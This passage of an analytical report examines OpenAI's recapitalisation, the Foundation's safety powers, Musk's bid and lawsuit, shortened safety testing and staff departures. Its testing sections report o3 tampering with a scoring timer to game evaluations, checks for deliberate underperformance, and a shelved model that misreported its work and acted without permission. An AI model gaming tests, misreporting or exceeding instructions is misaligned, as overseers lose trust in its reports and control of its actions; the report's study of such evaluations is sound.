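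They are probably right about the money, but the October agreement also gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's April announcement doesn't mention those methods or the panel, so a declaration of AGI might still have some effect.

### Musk's bid and the May reversal

In February 2025 Elon Musk offered $97.4bn for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid, according to Fortune (2025). Four days later the FT, citing people with direct knowledge of the discussions, reported that Altman and the directors were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board. The directors had made no firm decisions, according to Reuters' summary of the FT story, *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports* (2025).

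Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have been an ordinary minority shareholder, and a buyer with enough shares could have outvoted it. TipRanks noted in its summary that special voting rights would let the nonprofit overrule even the largest investors. The FT also mentioned a poison pill, which lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount to dilute a hostile bidder's stake. Ars Technica's *OpenAI board considers special voting powers to prevent Elon Musk takeover* noted that the FT said only that the board "could" consider one.

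The report on voting rights was accurate almost to the word. OpenAI's *Our structure* refers to "special voting and governance rights held solely by the OpenAI Foundation", as the nonprofit has been called since the recapitalisation. These rights come with a separate class of shares, Class N. The poison pill does not appear in the published terms.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, probably influenced the decision to keep the nonprofit in control more than Musk's bid did. When OpenAI announced the decision on 5 May in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025), it credited civic leaders and talks with the two attorneys general. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice also attributes the decision to the state's intervention. Both accounts suit the organisations giving them, but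 they agree, and the attorneys general could have taken OpenAI to court.

The bid may have had more influence on the price. In January 2025 the nonprofit was reportedly in line for a stake of about $30bn. Taylor, OpenAI's chair, had promised that it would receive "full value", which was hard to reconcile with $30bn after a bidder had offered three times as much. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) put the stake at more than $100bn in September, and the final figure was $130bn. The company's rising valuation accounts for much of this increase, but the nonprofit's percentage also rose, from somewhere between 9% and 19% to 26%.

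### What the Foundation still controls

The FT wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI was seeking to "convert into a for-profit company" and move away from its nonprofit origins. This fairly described the December plan, but OpenAI had dropped that plan's most important feature six weeks earlier, as the FT had reported in May. The business had already been for-profit since 2019. The recapitalisation removed the cap on investors' profits and gave them ordinary shares.

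*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) states that "the nonprofit remains in control". The best evidence is the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or issue other shares that carry a vote on directors. Microsoft has slightly more equity than the Foundation, 27% against 26%, but cannot appoint directors.

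The Foundation's strongest powers concern safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Foundation gave up a good deal elsewhere. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, calls the result a "substantial improvement" on that plan and a "significant downgrade" from the old structure. The mission used to come before profit in every decision, but now it must do so only in decisions about safety and security. The company can now make decisions about lobbying, for example, on commercial grounds. The Foundation has also lost its right to govern AGI, except through its safety powers and its choice of directors.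 Shareholders can now remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The financial exchange is harder to judge. The Foundation gave up all profits above the investors' caps, which could have been enormous if OpenAI built AGI and nothing if it didn't. In return it got its 26% stake and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed the old caps or how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot work out whether the Foundation did well. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed, when its safety committee might need to slow the company down.

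Other critics think the legal powers hardly matter. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 is a counterexample, but employees and investors reversed it within five days, which supports Weissman's argument.

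There is now some evidence against him. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused others by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and counts it as compliance with the agreements, but adds that the committee is made up of part-time directors and has no publicly disclosed dedicated staff. When Taylor was asked in court whether the nonprofit employed people to research AI safety, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". The question was only about research staff, but this was still an odd way for the chair of both boards to describe the body that is supposed to have the final word on safety.

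The overlap between those boards is the biggest weakness. When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the people meant to remove failing company directors were mostly those same directors. OpenAI agreed that a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. By early September 2026, with less than two months left, it had not named one. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control of the company.

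### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose also named Microsoft and asked the court to void its partnership with OpenAI. After the May 2025 reversal, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told the FT that the charity was still handing its assets to private people, including Altman, "for private gain".

The recapitalisation had closed by the time the case went to trial. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge adopted the finding, so OpenAI and Microsoft won. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to use its assets for charity, or whether the restructuring was lawful or fair to the nonprofit.

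The attorneys general did not settle those questions either. California's attorney general agreed not to object but reserved all rights. That agreement relied on OpenAI's own information and on its representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The memorandum also provides that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation. Musk's delay does not bind either state, so both could still sue if OpenAI broke its commitments.

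## Shortened safety testing and staff departures

The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release, but only if the model has been tested well enough to reveal a reason. On 11 April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 2025) that OpenAI had cut its safety tests from months to days. Eight people familiar with the tests told her they had become less thorough as the company hurried to keep its lead over rivals. Five days later, OpenAI released o3, the reasoning model at the centre of the story, with a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and risks. Outsiders could use the card to check much of what she had written.

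Criddle's article contained three specific complaints about OpenAI's evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and what risks it carries:

- Some testers had less than a week with o3. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months.
- OpenAI had promised to test customised versions of its models but had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker one. The method is fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on, say, virology data to see what a misuser could draw out of it.
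- OpenAI ran tests on checkpoints, versions saved before training was finished, and then released something slightly different.

OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. It attributed the shorter testing time to automated tests and other efficiencies. It also said there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it released, and it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the FT that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

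### From months to days

The sourcing is better than in much of the FT's coverage of the 2023 crisis. Eight sources is a lot, and the tester who called the rush to release o3 "reckless" was working on the model at the time and presumably risked losing that work by speaking. But outside testers have an interest in longer assignments, so the complaint still needs to be checked against dates.

OpenAI (2025) reported in the o3 system card that METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, spent 15 days testing o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The Decoder put METR's evaluation at three weeks, which is the same length if OpenAI counted working days. Both are longer than the "less than a week" that Criddle reported, but she was writing about only some testers. Two firms and the American and British governments' AI institutes also tested o3, and OpenAI did not publish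 how long they had, so her claim could be true of any of them.

In a passage quoted by TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said the evaluation was done "in a relatively short time". It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

The table shows how long outside testers had with a series of OpenAI models. Most of the data comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model researched that compilation and miclchen only spot-checked it, though it quotes OpenAI's and METR's own reports for nearly every entry.

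| Model | Release | Outside testers' time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months, according to the FT's sources |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About ten weeks for outside experts trying to provoke harmful answers |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR: six days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: seven days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR: 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: three weeks |
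| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group: eight days |

METR therefore had more time with o3 than with either of the two earlier models. It got its GPT-4.5 checkpoint only a week before the release. OpenAI had begun shortening its tests at least seven months before the FT's story, and probably earlier. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week that spring. This is compatible with the ten weeks in the table, because the Post was describing OpenAI's own tests, not those of the outside experts, who had early versions from March.

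The GPT-4o case also shows why the FT's comparison between GPT-4 and o3 is a little unfair. Outside experts probed GPT-4 in an open-ended way for months, while METR runs a set of prepared tasks, which should take less time. Testing time did fall, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop came from doing the same work faster.

### Checkpoints and fine-tuned models

The complaint about checkpoints is partly right for o3. METR did test earlier checkpoints, but OpenAI also gave outside assessors the final launch candidates and ran a last round of automated tests on them itself. Criddle could not have known this because the system card did not exist yet. Her description does fit METR's work on GPT-4.5.

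Only OpenAI and the testers who had both versions could judge whether the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released model. When the two government institutes tested o1, an earlier model, they were careful to call their results a partial assessment of its capabilities "at a particular point in time" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Developers also have good reason to test versions they will never release, because a public model's refusals can hide its capabilities. In one set of questions about making biological weapons, the o3 launch candidate refused all those about operational planning. A version that OpenAI had trained to answer any request scored above 20% in every category.

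Criddle's claim about fine-tuning is the best supported. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* found that the safety report for o3-mini, a model from earlier in 2025, included a fine-tuned result only for the older GPT-4o, on one biological task.

On 15 April, four days after the FT's story, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Criddle had quoted, pointed out that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes him as writing that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," though he was happy overall to see the policy updated. On 16 April, o3 became the first model OpenAI released under the new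 version. If Criddle's sources were right, OpenAI was falling short of its own policy when she published, but no longer was when o3 came out, because the requirement had been dropped.

OpenAI still did some fine-tuning. It trained o3 to answer any request, but this only stops the model from refusing and adds no expertise. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that further fine-tuning could bring out more capability than its tests had found. It later did the harder kind, which tries to add expertise, on gpt-oss, its models that anyone can download and retrain. It also asked outsiders to review the method, as described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It is sensible to focus this work on open models, since users of a closed model can retrain it only if OpenAI lets them, but that leaves open what a thief with a copy of the closed model could do.

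The new framework also lends some support to what the FT's sources said about competition. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So OpenAI accepts that rivals' behaviour can affect its safety policy. The claim that it shortened the o3 tests for that reason rests only on the FT's sources.

### What a short test can miss

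In one of METR's tasks, a model has to make code for graphics chips run faster, and the result is scored using a timer. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that it recorded almost no time.

METR caught models cheating in an evaluation it considered short, so a short test can find serious problems, but it is more likely to misjudge how often they occur. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that METR first looked at runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating and discovered far more, because many attempts had failed and so had not raised the score. A tester with six days might well have stopped after the first step.

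One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months. No test in the table since GPT-4o would have been long enough to find them. But the source did not say which capabilities they were, and today's testers know better where to look.

More time for testing would not solve every problem. METR also wrote in April 2025 that capability tests before release are not enough on their own to manage the risks. OpenAI found the same a year later, when its staff began using a model built for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Another month of the same evaluations would probably not have caught these failures either.

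### Testing since the FT's story

METR's access improved with GPT-5 in August 2025. It could use an AI model to review GPT-5's written reasoning, and it concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR got the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards) and information about incidents inside OpenAI.

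This did not produce a better measurement. METR estimates how long a person would take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) put this at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and considered neither figure robust. Access to the model's reasoning may also become less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that monitoring such reasoning was becoming a less effective check.

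METR takes no payment for this work, but OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. It also warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that drew on confidential information.

The FT wrote that the EU's AI Act would force companies to test their most powerful models from later in 2025. The rules took effect that August, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of meeting the rules, gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of adequate testing time for most risks and test methods, and applies the same standard to outside evaluators. AI for Less Suffering quotes a Commission list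 of signatories that includes OpenAI. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 came fairly close to 20 business days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 fell well short, although a group that runs tests it has already built may not need a month.

One of Criddle's sources had said of the AI companies, "They are just not prioritising public safety at all." The best evidence against this, at least for OpenAI in 2026, is the company's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest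 AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

OpenAI made this expensive decision because of its own tests, so somebody there was reading the results and could act on them. But a model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. A harder test of OpenAI's priorities would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous only in the wrong hands.

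In November OpenAI gave outsiders more access by signing agreements with four groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls embedded assessors. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, looking at training and internal use as well as evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

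The reasoning behind these arrangements goes beyond the complaint in the FT's story, in which a former OpenAI employee told Criddle it was bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is also inadequate, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally, often long before release. Having outsiders follow a model from training to launch would address both complaints.

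In September Altman pledged "employee level" access for outside evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet the pledge.

### Why senior staff left

Adler and Daniel Kokotajlo, the two critics Criddle named, had both worked at OpenAI. Former employees are valuable sources on safety, but for years many could not speak freely. Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that they could lose vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the practice, but polite farewells from staff who left before then are weak evidence that they left happy.

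When Sutskever resigned in May 2024, six months after voting to remove Altman, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". That is hard to take at face value, given the case he had made against Altman. The company he founded the next month, Safe Superintelligence, is probably a better guide to his reasons for leaving. He promised to keep its research free from short-term commercial pressure.

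Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led the team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned the same week and was much blunter. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recalls that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over safety. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Of all the departures, Leike's is the best established as being over safety, because he said so under his own name and Altman partly agreed.

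The reason for Murati's resignation in September 2024 is less clear. She said she wanted time and space for her own exploration, and she later founded an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, resigned on the same day, while OpenAI was negotiating its $157bn funding round. Altman said the three had decided independently, although the timing made their exits look like a protest. Murati's later testimony about Altman's management does not show that she left over safety.

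Criddle's February 2026 story for the FT, which Ars Technica carried as *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, cited ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT. The FT linked this shift to the departures of Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research; Andrea Vallone, who worked on how models should respond to users in distress; and Tom Cunningham, an economist.

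The explanation fits Tworek well, since he had said publicly that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. It fits Cunningham and Vallone less well. According to Wired, Cunningham complained that the economics team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company, which is a worry about independence. Vallone's work was about ChatGPT, so a company that put ChatGPT first had no obvious reason to neglect it, unless it valued growth more than the users she was trying to protect.

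Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the story's premise and told the FT that long-term research still used most of the company's computing power. He and the ten employees could both be right, because OpenAI counts work on the next model for ChatGPT as research, and the people who left wanted to do other work.
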